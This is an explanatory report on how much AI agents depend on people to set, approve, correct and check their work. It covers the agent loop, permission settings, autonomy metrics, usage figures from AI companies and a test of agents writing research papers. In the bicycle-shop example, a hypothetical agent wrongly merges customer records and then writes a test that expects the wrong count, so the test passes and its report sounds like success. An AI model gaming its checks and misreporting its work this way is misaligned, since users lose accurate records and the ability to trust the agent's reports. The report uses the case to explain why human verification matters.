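# How much AI agents depend on people to set, supervise and correct their work

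## What people do when an agent works for them

Most people first used language models as chatbots, which replied to typed questions with text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal a person has given it. The tools are ordinary software for tasks such as reading a file, running a command, searching the web or sending an email, and they let the model change things outside the conversation. Companies now sell agents that write programs, file expense claims and sort email, and one instruction can start work that would take a person hours. Someone still has to decide that the work is worth doing, describe it, and check afterwards that it was done correctly.

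### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, files, permissions and a way to ask the user. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) separates the harness from the environment, which is the files, websites and databases the agent acts on. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks and files fixed and changes only the harness. The same model can do better or worse at the same task depending on the harness.

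Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The user types an instruction. The harness adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which also holds standing instructions, a list of tools, the folders the agent may write to and the rules for when it must ask permission.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
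3. If the model requested a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times.
5. When the model returns a message instead of a tool call, the loop stops and control passes back to the user.

A turn is one stretch of agent work between two human inputs, and a session is a whole exchange of one or more turns. In the message that ends a turn, the agent may report finished work or ask the user a question. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing in this basic loop tests whether the work is right.

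The prompt grows with every step, and a model can take in only so much text at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that detailed instructions they gave early in a conversation can get lost this way.

### Six points at which a person can enter

A person can take part in this process by choosing the problem, writing the instructions, answering the agent's questions, approving or watching its steps, correcting it during the run, and checking the result. For example, the owner of a bicycle shop might want an agent to move 3,000 customer records from an old database to a new one.

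Before the agent starts, she has already chosen its job. She could have asked it to fix the shop's broken booking form, but she picks the records because the old database's supplier has written to say that support ends in spring. The loop doesn't start without a prompt from her. A schedule could start a run while she sleeps, but somebody would have chosen the job when setting up the schedule. If she gave the agent a broad brief, such as "improve the shop's systems", it would choose a job using only what it could find in the files. It wouldn't find the supplier's letter, which is on her desk.

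Next she writes the instructions. The task specification is everything the owner and the harness tell the agent about what to do, what to avoid and what counts as done. It can include more than what she types. Claude Code, for example, also reads a file of standing project instructions. She types: "Move all customer records to the new database and remove duplicates." This task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions leave open a choice that matters to the person who gave it. Sixty pairs of records share a phone number. Some are one customer entered twice, and others are couples. Another 400 records have a blank where the form asks about marketing email. If she adds nothing, the agent must still do something with each of these records. It could plausibly merge every pair with the same number, which would erase one person from each couple.

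The agent can close some of these gaps by looking at the data. Anthropic separates them from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. For example, the agent can work out the old database's date format by reading a few hundred dates. But no file records whether staff left a field blank because someone refused to answer or because nobody asked, so a well-behaved agent asks the user.

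If the owner is away when the agent asks a question, what happens next depends on the harness. In Anthropic's kit for developers, the agent asks multiple-choice questions and pauses until someone responds, however long that takes. In OpenClaw, another harness, the agent waits 15 minutes by default and then continues on its best judgment. An owner back from lunch could find a migration still half-finished in Anthropic's kit, or learn that an OpenClaw agent had subscribed 400 customers to a newsletter without waiting any longer for an answer.

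She may also have to approve steps. In an approval prompt, the harness asks the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. The auto-approve setting lets the agent act without these prompts. OpenAI lets users set Codex to ask before any command outside a trusted set, to ask only when the agent needs to go beyond a fenced-off part of the computer, or never to ask. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it edits anything. A plan that reads "copy records, merge by phone number, delete old table" would show the owner both the problem with the couples and the risk of the deletion on one screen.

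When nobody is there to approve actions, the outcome again depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, if a script starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, Claude Code refuses every action that needs approval unless somebody allowed the action in advance. The shop's migration might then stall before its first write. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request. With full access and no prompts, the agent deletes the old table. Claude Code's snapshots let a user undo file edits but not database changes, so the owner would need a backup.

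The owner can step in during the run without being asked. Claude Code lets a user stop the agent with a key, or type a correction that the model reads once the current tool calls finish. Watching the steps, the owner sees the agent merge a couple into one customer and types "couples are two people". If she is absent, the agent builds on the wrong merge by attaching both order histories to the merged record. It then writes a test that expects the lower number of customers, and the test passes.

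Her correction is an intervention, meaning human input that changes or unblocks an agent's work after the agent has started. Researchers count interventions in different ways. *HERA* (2026), a paper on an agent that measures quantum devices, counts every message the operator sends after granting autonomy, however minor, except those resent because of a provider's outage. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the actions that a security system cannot show to comply with its policy. It assumes that a person would approve each one, so it needs no live person. If the owner typed "looks good so far", her message would add one intervention to the HERA count and none to the other.

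The owner's last task is to check the result. The agent's closing message reads "3,000 records read, 2,940 written, 60 duplicates merged", which sounds like success. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification has to compare the observed state with what the person asked for, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. The owner could open twenty records she knows well, or look up the customers who once told her to stop emailing them. If she skips this check, the agent's turn ends the same way, and customers will be the ones to discover any errors.

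Oversight consists of watching, approving, stopping, correcting and checking an agent's work. People make a different kind of contribution when they choose the job, describe it and answer questions about it, because they give the agent the information it needs to do the right thing.

### Why autonomy has no single measure

To see how autonomous the shop's agent is, suppose the owner runs it on the same records three times, each time from a fresh copy. The job would take a freelance database specialist about six hours.

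| Run (invented figures) | Longest stretch without human input | Tool calls between human inputs | Difficulty in human time | Unassisted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner approves steps and answers questions; records correct | 2 minutes | 3 | 6 hours | No |
| Auto-approve, short instruction, nobody present; couples merged | 40 minutes | 150 | 6 hours | No |
| Auto-approve, full instructions, nobody present; records correct | 12 minutes | 60 | 6 hours | Yes |

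The second run is the most autonomous by both running time and number of steps, and it is the one that damaged the records. The third run is shorter because better instructions helped the agent avoid some dead ends.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. It calls this running time an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy, because a faster model shortens it and a more ambitious task lengthens it. Running time also depends on what is counted. *HERA* separates active time from standby, when the agent is waiting for the operator or for a provider to recover, and from wall-clock time, which includes both. If the owner takes an hour to answer a question, wall-clock time grows by an hour even though the agent has done no more work.

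Counting an agent's steps between human inputs doesn't require measuring time, but the count depends heavily on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In those sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve.

Many headlines about agents rely on a measure of task difficulty in human hours. The evaluation group METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of difficulty, and that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times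 faster than people do. METR (2026) also rejects the common interpretation of the horizon as how long an AI can work independently. The tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, which the owner's one-line request lacked. A six-hour horizon would suggest roughly even odds on a migration that would take a human expert six hours, with every rule written out, but the owner could not work out from it how long she can safely stay away.

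*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) argues that human completion time reflects differences between the people doing a task as well as the task's difficulty. It instead sorts tasks by complexity, computes the share the agent completes at each level, and defines autonomy as the highest level at which that share clears a set threshold. This avoids relying on completion time, but someone still has to choose the threshold. An agent that gets one migration in five wrong would pass with a threshold of 75% and fail with one of 90%.

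Unassisted success means completing a task with no intervention after the first instruction. This measure comes closest to what the owner means by "on its own", but it doesn't distinguish an agent that needed one answer from one that needed fifty. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* allows for that difference with TCR@k, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k interventions each. At k = 0, only fully autonomous completions count, and with no limit on k the measure shows only whether the agent can solve the task. If every approval and answer counts as an intervention, the owner's first run fails at k = 0 and passes once k is at least the number of approvals and answers she gave.

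The measures also differ in real data. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the median turn in Claude Code around January 2026 lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, and it treats autonomy as the result of the model's behavior, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On that scale, the shop's agent can change level when the owner changes a setting.

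### Input the agent needs and input people choose to keep

People may give input because the agent cannot do that part of the work, or because they prefer to keep it themselves. The shop's staff need to fill in the blank marketing field because only they know the answer. The agent is able to delete the old table itself, but the owner chooses to approve the deletion first because she cannot undo it.

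A rough test is whether the agent, given the same access and authority as the person, would do that part as well as the person does. The test classifies some cases differently from how they first appear. A missing password stops an agent as completely as a missing skill does, but often somebody has decided to withhold the password. *HERA* gives a clear example of input that people choose to provide even though the agent doesn't need their skill. In one mode, its agent writes each measurement step and the operator executes it. The operator adds no skill that the agent lacks, because in another mode the agent executes the steps itself.

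Records of use seldom show whether the agent needed a person's input or the person simply chose to give it. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions, 12% of the agent's stops were requests for missing credentials or access, and in 7% of interruptions people wanted to take the next step themselves. The largest group of stops, 35%, offered the user a choice between approaches. Some of those choices must have depended on preferences that only the user knew, but in other cases the agent could presumably have picked an option and carried on. Anthropic also found that people make about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it, but these shares do not show how many of those decisions the agent could have made itself.

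Some evidence suggests that people give much of this input by choice. The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily from October 2025 to January 2026. If gains in capability alone had caused the growth, turn length should have jumped with each new model release. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That seems plausible, though the evidence comes from one company's product, used mostly for programming, where users can test the work fairly easily. Much of the human input in that period may also not have been a considered choice, because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions, which removes most of those prompts without changing what the model can do.

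## How much human input agents receive in current use

People today still give agents a lot of input, though the amount varies by product and user. The most detailed figures come from the companies that make agents, because those companies have the usage logs. These figures describe programmers far better than other users.

### Claude Code users

Anthropic used two sets of records for the study of agent autonomy it published in February 2026. The first covers whole Claude Code sessions, so Anthropic could see where a person stepped in. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to judge those tool calls one at a time. Because privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the transcripts, Claude read and categorized them, and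 the researchers checked its judgments against internal data where they could.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suspects these turns got shorter because new users changed the mix of work, as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at their jobs.

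*AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) found a similar pattern in records of Claude Code use at companies from spring 2026. Its researchers work for Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the output of engineering teams. The median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. One minute is the lowest value that Jellyfish's formula can give, so the median is less informative than it looks. The longest runs also include a lot of waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because an automated build-and-test process had not finished, and another only ran a scheduled check every ten minutes. Anthropic also measures elapsed time, so its longest turns presumably include some waiting.

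Jellyfish also estimated how closely people supervised each turn, using the share of the turn's time in which a person was active. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Part of this difference arises because the same amount of help takes up a smaller share of a longer turn. Two minutes of typing is most of a three-minute turn but almost none of a 90-minute one. Jellyfish also couldn't tell whether someone who typed during a run was correcting the agent or just adding information.

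A later Anthropic study, from June 2026, covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten agent actions on average. In sessions where the user made more than 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, the agent took about eight actions per turn. Where Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took about sixteen. Even users who left most of the planning to the agent usually sent another prompt fairly soon.

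The June study left out non-interactive use, such as a script that starts an agent overnight. Anthropic says this kind of use is a substantial share of activity. Agents probably receive less human input overall than these figures suggest, since a person is less likely to be present during those runs.

As people gain experience, they more often let agents act without approval, but they also interrupt them more. In the February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

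Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway. The auto-approve data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who completed 750 sessions in those few months was an unusually heavy user from the start. The product also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so auto-approve may have risen partly because people found the setting.

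The average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether the agent succeeded.

### Agents that other companies build

Tool calls from Anthropic's API give a rough picture of agents outside Claude Code. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and about 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

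These percentages could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from people who aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a company may have an employee review an agent's work in another system before using it, and Anthropic would not see that review.

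The sample also gives long tasks extra weight. An agent that makes 200 small edits to a program is 200 times as likely to appear as one that makes a single call to book a restaurant table. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

People were less involved when agents worked on complex tasks than on simple ones. They were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who leave the agent alone more.

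Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that develop AI agents and collected 306 survey responses for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They then kept the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. The developers tended to use static workflows, in which they fixed the sequence of steps in advance and had the model carry out each one.

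One team interviewed has an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval so that clinicians don't have to. Another team's agent helps software engineers sort through incidents. Experts usually make the final check on what the agents produce. Several teams released their agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is around to notice them. Two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had systems that could run in the background. This leaves time for a person to review the result before anyone acts on it.

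These figures describe a particular group of developers in 2025. The teams that named their models mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all now several generations old. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional networks and recruited survey respondents at events for people who build agents. The developers described their own systems, and the researchers did not check the answers against logs. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how developers approach the problem and warn against treating them as "fixed prevalence estimates". The ten-step figure still shows how tightly many businesses limited their agents at a time when Claude Code users were already letting some sessions run for 45 minutes.

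### Agents inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies use agents heavily and understand them well, so they are the people most likely to be able to let an agent work unsupervised.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. Success rates generally rose over those months, but in the last six months of the data, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

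As with METR's time horizon, the hours are human time, although Fortune (2026) reported them as the time that the agents took.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, this time with an updated method and with unassisted success as the main measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
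|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate of unassisted success also depends heavily on the type of work. For August 1 to October 18, OpenAI put it at 79% when agents monitored training runs for problems and 25% when they wrote inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

The 25% rate counts only tasks that agents completed without help, and the other 75% presumably includes some that succeeded after a person stepped in. The summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrongly treats all of that 75% as failures when it states that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". If agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, with people intervening in 35 of those 60, then 58% of the successful tasks would have involved an intervention,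 which is the kind of figure OpenAI gave in September. The unassisted success rate, the November measure, would be 25%, and the failure rate would be 40%.

OpenAI's researchers also have less time now to supervise each hour of agent work. In mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. In October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the average was 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of running time. A researcher who spent all eight hours supervising could have given each agent hour about 19 minutes in August and about 10 in October. Interventions may therefore become rarer because agents need less help or because researchers have too little time to check their work. The success rates suggest that at least some of the decline comes from better agents, provided the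 classifier identifies success correctly.

In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share had been 50% the previous fall. The 88% and 75% figures are compatible because a human can steer a change that AI writes entirely, for example by rejecting an agent's first attempt at a bug fix and accepting its second.

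Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of the share of the company's own research and development that AI leads, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives many of the details. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, and Claude rated each type of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full automation. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. None of the work measured had reached full automation, in which people have no part.

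People who supervise agents at a large scale don't read everything the agents do. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and automated monitors did nearly all of the checking. Each week these monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those went to human reviewers, according to IT之家. The employees who set the tasks also saw some of the work, but the monitoring figures don't measure how much.

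### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

Comparing these percentages doesn't show which agents need the most help, because they measure different things despite sounding alike. In the bicycle shop example, suppose the agent writes and runs a program to move the customer records, using 100 tool calls. After the fiftieth call, the owner types "couples are two people", and the agent fixes its program and finishes the job correctly. Each measure would record that session differently.

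| Measure | Published figure | The shop's session |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in Claude Code | 5% to 9% of turns | 1 of 2 turns |
| Human in the loop, API tool calls | 73% of calls | Up to 100 of 100 calls |
| Steps before intervention, deployed agents | At most 10 in 68% of systems | 50 steps |
| Unassisted success, four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 35% in October 2026 | 0 of 1 tasks |
| Code changes that a human steered or contributed to | About 88% | 1 of 1 changes |

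The agent's owner typed four words. The agent looks more independent than most deployed systems by one measure, but completely dependent on her by another. Counting tool calls can make a single conversation look like constant supervision.

The people involved also differ. A programmer uses Claude Code by choice, can test the result, and can take over at any moment. The developers Pan and colleagues studied decide once how much freedom an agent gets, and that decision then applies to everyone who uses the system. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The shop owner, who knows her customers but may never have read code, has little in common with any of these groups.

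Most of the figures also depend on an AI system's interpretation of the records. Anthropic checked its classifier by hand and reported which way it tends to err on human involvement. OpenAI sensibly excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, but its success rates therefore describe work whose results are easy to recognize. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, the published rates are too high. They could also be too low, since researchers may rarely record that an easy job went well.

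Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that people change what they delegate, as OpenAI warned in November. The unassisted success rate was 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference and serving code. If a team delegated only these two types of work, and monitoring made up 30% of its tasks, its overall rate would be about 41%. Raising monitoring's share to 60% would lift the overall rate to about 57%, even if the agents had not improved. These shares are hypothetical, but monitoring was among the kinds of work that OpenAI saw growing between January and August. OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a human, which removes only part of the problem because a two-hour monitoring task and a two-hour coding task fall in the same group.

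Delegation can also lower the rate. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it jobs they would once have done themselves, and some of those jobs will fail. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate how much the agents improved. A change in the mix of tasks seems unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, but OpenAI has published nothing that separates its effect from that of better agents.

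Comparisons within a single series are more reliable. The fall in interventions among Anthropic's employees and the rise in unassisted success at OpenAI were each measured with one method, at one organization, over several months. Both suggest that human input per task fell, but they are a poor guide to how much input agents need in a hospital or a law firm.

### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic calls the unused autonomy it sees in its February data a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, much of the human input in these figures is unnecessary. The developers Pan and colleagues studied would probably disagree. They named reliability as their main problem and limited their agents because of it.

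The steady growth of the longest turns, without jumps at new models, is fairly weak evidence for Anthropic's view that more than the model limits how long agents run. It concerns one turn in a thousand, and the trend reversed when the user base changed, so it depends a good deal on who is using the product. jellyfishresearch did see a jump in spring 2026. After Claude Opus 4.7 was released, the 99.9th percentile for that model rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90, within its predecessor's normal range of 70 to 100 minutes. It looks as if people tried out the new model and then went back to their usual habits. If so, this gives Anthropic some support, since habit seems to limit the length of runs at least as much as the model does.

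The figures for Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive because they also measure success. Interventions fell by more than a third while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so intervening less evidently didn't make the work worse. But Anthropic also released new models between August and December 2025, so its employees may have intervened less because the agent had improved. In that case, they were using the new capability about as fast as it arrived. The later rise in AI-led work at Anthropic, from under 1% to 26% in six months, could likewise have happened because staff had been holding back in February or because the models improved a lot by August.

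Anthropic also compared its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR has since estimated a longer horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, of 16 hours or more, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. But an agent still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and very few businesses would let an agent file insurance requests unsupervised if it got half of them wrong.

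Much depends on what it means for a model to "handle" a task. In Anthropic's comparison, succeeding half the time is enough. Pan and colleagues define reliability as correct behavior that stays consistent over time, which is much more demanding. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a ten-step job correctly about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so their success rate usually falls more slowly. Even so, this accumulation of errors helps explain why a developer might stop a fairly good agent after ten steps and have someone check its work.

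The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Pan and colleagues write that organizations "deliberately trade capability for controllability", acknowledging that the organizations' agents could do more than they are allowed to. The developers don't regard the unused capability as waste, because limiting the agents avoids errors that developers would otherwise have to find and fix. They often lack an easy way to find those errors. Three-quarters of the teams did without formal benchmarks and relied on experts' feedback or on comparing versions with live users. A programmer, by contrast, can usually run tests and go back to the previous version if the tests fail.

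The user's expertise also matters. In Anthropic's June data, sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when it rated them intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value. Verified success requires hard evidence such as passing tests, so the low rates don't mean that most sessions failed. But the gap suggests that some people could safely give an agent more freedom, while others who did so would mostly have it work longer on the wrong thing.

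OpenAI's researchers probably provide the best available test of whether people step in mainly out of habit or distrust, because they use agents heavily. The median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and more than two-thirds of the researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. Even so, agents completed only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. In interviews, the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. If habit or distrust were the main reason people step in, the rates for this group would likely be much higher.

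Some of their interventions may still have been unnecessary. Among the interruptions that Anthropic sampled in Claude Code, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which the agent presumably needed. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. An agent might have finished some of those tasks if the person had waited, but they would still count as assisted under OpenAI's measure.

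Anthropic's claim seems right for some work but wrong as a general rule. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing inference code. Even with the same models and staff, there could easily be unused autonomy in the first kind of work and none in the second. The claim is most plausible for routine programming in early 2026, when users had good tests and the product asked for permission by default. It is least plausible for the deployed systems of 2025, whose developers had tried to make their agents reliable and settled on short workflows. Models have improved a great deal since, so those developers might well choose looser limits today.

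All of the figures here come from people who chose their own level of supervision. An experienced user who turns on auto-approve has usually picked a task that suits it, so a good result is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone did the same. A proper test would randomly assign similar tasks to closer or looser supervision and compare the finished work, including errors found weeks later.

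## Who chooses the problem

Usage records begin with a person's first instruction, so they omit someone's earlier decision about what the agent should work on. That decision may matter more than anything people contribute later.

Defining a problem takes several kinds of judgment. The bicycle shop's owner saw that something was worth doing when she read the supplier's letter. She chose to ask how to move the records, although she could have asked whether the shop needed most of them. She also had to decide what would count as an answer, such as every customer appearing exactly once in the new database. Later she might have to stop or change course, for example if the new database had no place for repair histories. Finishing the migration would then be a mistake even if every step worked.

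A person can do part of the work of choosing a problem and leave the rest to an agent. A mathematician who gives an agent a famous conjecture leaves it very little of this work, because other people noticed the problem long ago, stated it precisely and agreed that only a proof or a counterexample would settle it. If a manager asks for "something useful about why customers leave", the agent has to do nearly all of the work, including choosing the exact question and deciding what would count as an answer.

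### Where agents work in OpenAI's research organization

The most detailed public picture of how this work divides inside a company comes from AI research itself. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the work of a frontier AI company into six phases:

| Phase | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing what to start, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
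| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments and other groups' work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided these phases into more than sixty tasks. It used finer divisions for tasks that need "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

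OpenAI used the phases to classify its coding agents' tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning, which presumably belongs to the decide phase, had grown too but was still "a minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote.

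A share of tokens shows what agents use their output for, but it is a poor guide to who decides, because a decision takes few words. Suppose an agent compares ten possible experiments in 2,000 tokens, picks one, and then uses two million tokens to write and debug the code for it. Planning would make up 0.1% of its output, even though the agent chose the experiment. Another agent might write a 40,000-token strategy paper that nobody reads. This would raise the share of planning but wouldn't decide anything.

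The token count also leaves out whatever people do without an agent, such as two researchers settling next month's priorities over lunch. It can also miss decisions that agents make in the middle of other work. If an agent monitoring a training run stops the run and restarts it from an earlier point, a classifier would probably label those tokens as "running".

OpenAI's own description is more direct evidence. The company says that people still choose the research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and make the final call on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. In November, according to Udinmwen, it still called humans "central to AI development". OpenAI has an interest in reassuring the public about this, but it has just as strong an interest in advertising how much it has automated. The description also fits the milestone OpenAI announced in September, an "automated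 research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, so somebody else has to define the tasks. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0, where people don't use AI for it, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. A rating like this for a task such as choosing next quarter's projects would give a much better indication of who decides than a token count would. Epoch AI says its ratings are quite subjective.

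### A test with two unpublished papers

If researchers seldom ask agents to plan, their logs can't show how well agents would do it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested part of this ability directly. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the findings or have learned them in training. The teams wrote one central question from each paper without hinting at promising approaches. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which members of the original teams reviewed as they would a conference submission.

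One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models get worse without warning when new data differ from their training data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed harmlessly.

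Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had $3,000 in API credit, rented processors for experiments, open access to the web, and an initial deadline of five days. The researchers stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by one day, and ask for a rewrite because the papers were unreadable. None of this help concerned the research questions.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and the median estimate of the agents' chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

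The agents handled the engineering better than the collaborators had expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the OpenClaw bug was the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Both reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents had more trouble deciding which ideas to keep. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It spent its remaining hundred-plus hours arguing that no such alarm could exist, a conclusion that the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap" from a few failed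 attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

Neither agent started over, although both had plenty of warning. Each could send its draft to a second agent, which saw only that draft and a review form. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded to serious and minor problems in much the same way, by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

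In this test, people had noticed the problems and written the questions. The question about tables even described what the alarm should take as input and when it should go off. The agents lacked a sense of how much evidence a convincing answer needs, and were unwilling to abandon an approach that wasn't working. The test therefore shows little about whether agents can spot a question worth asking, though it would be odd to trust them with that if they cannot tell when an answer is poor.

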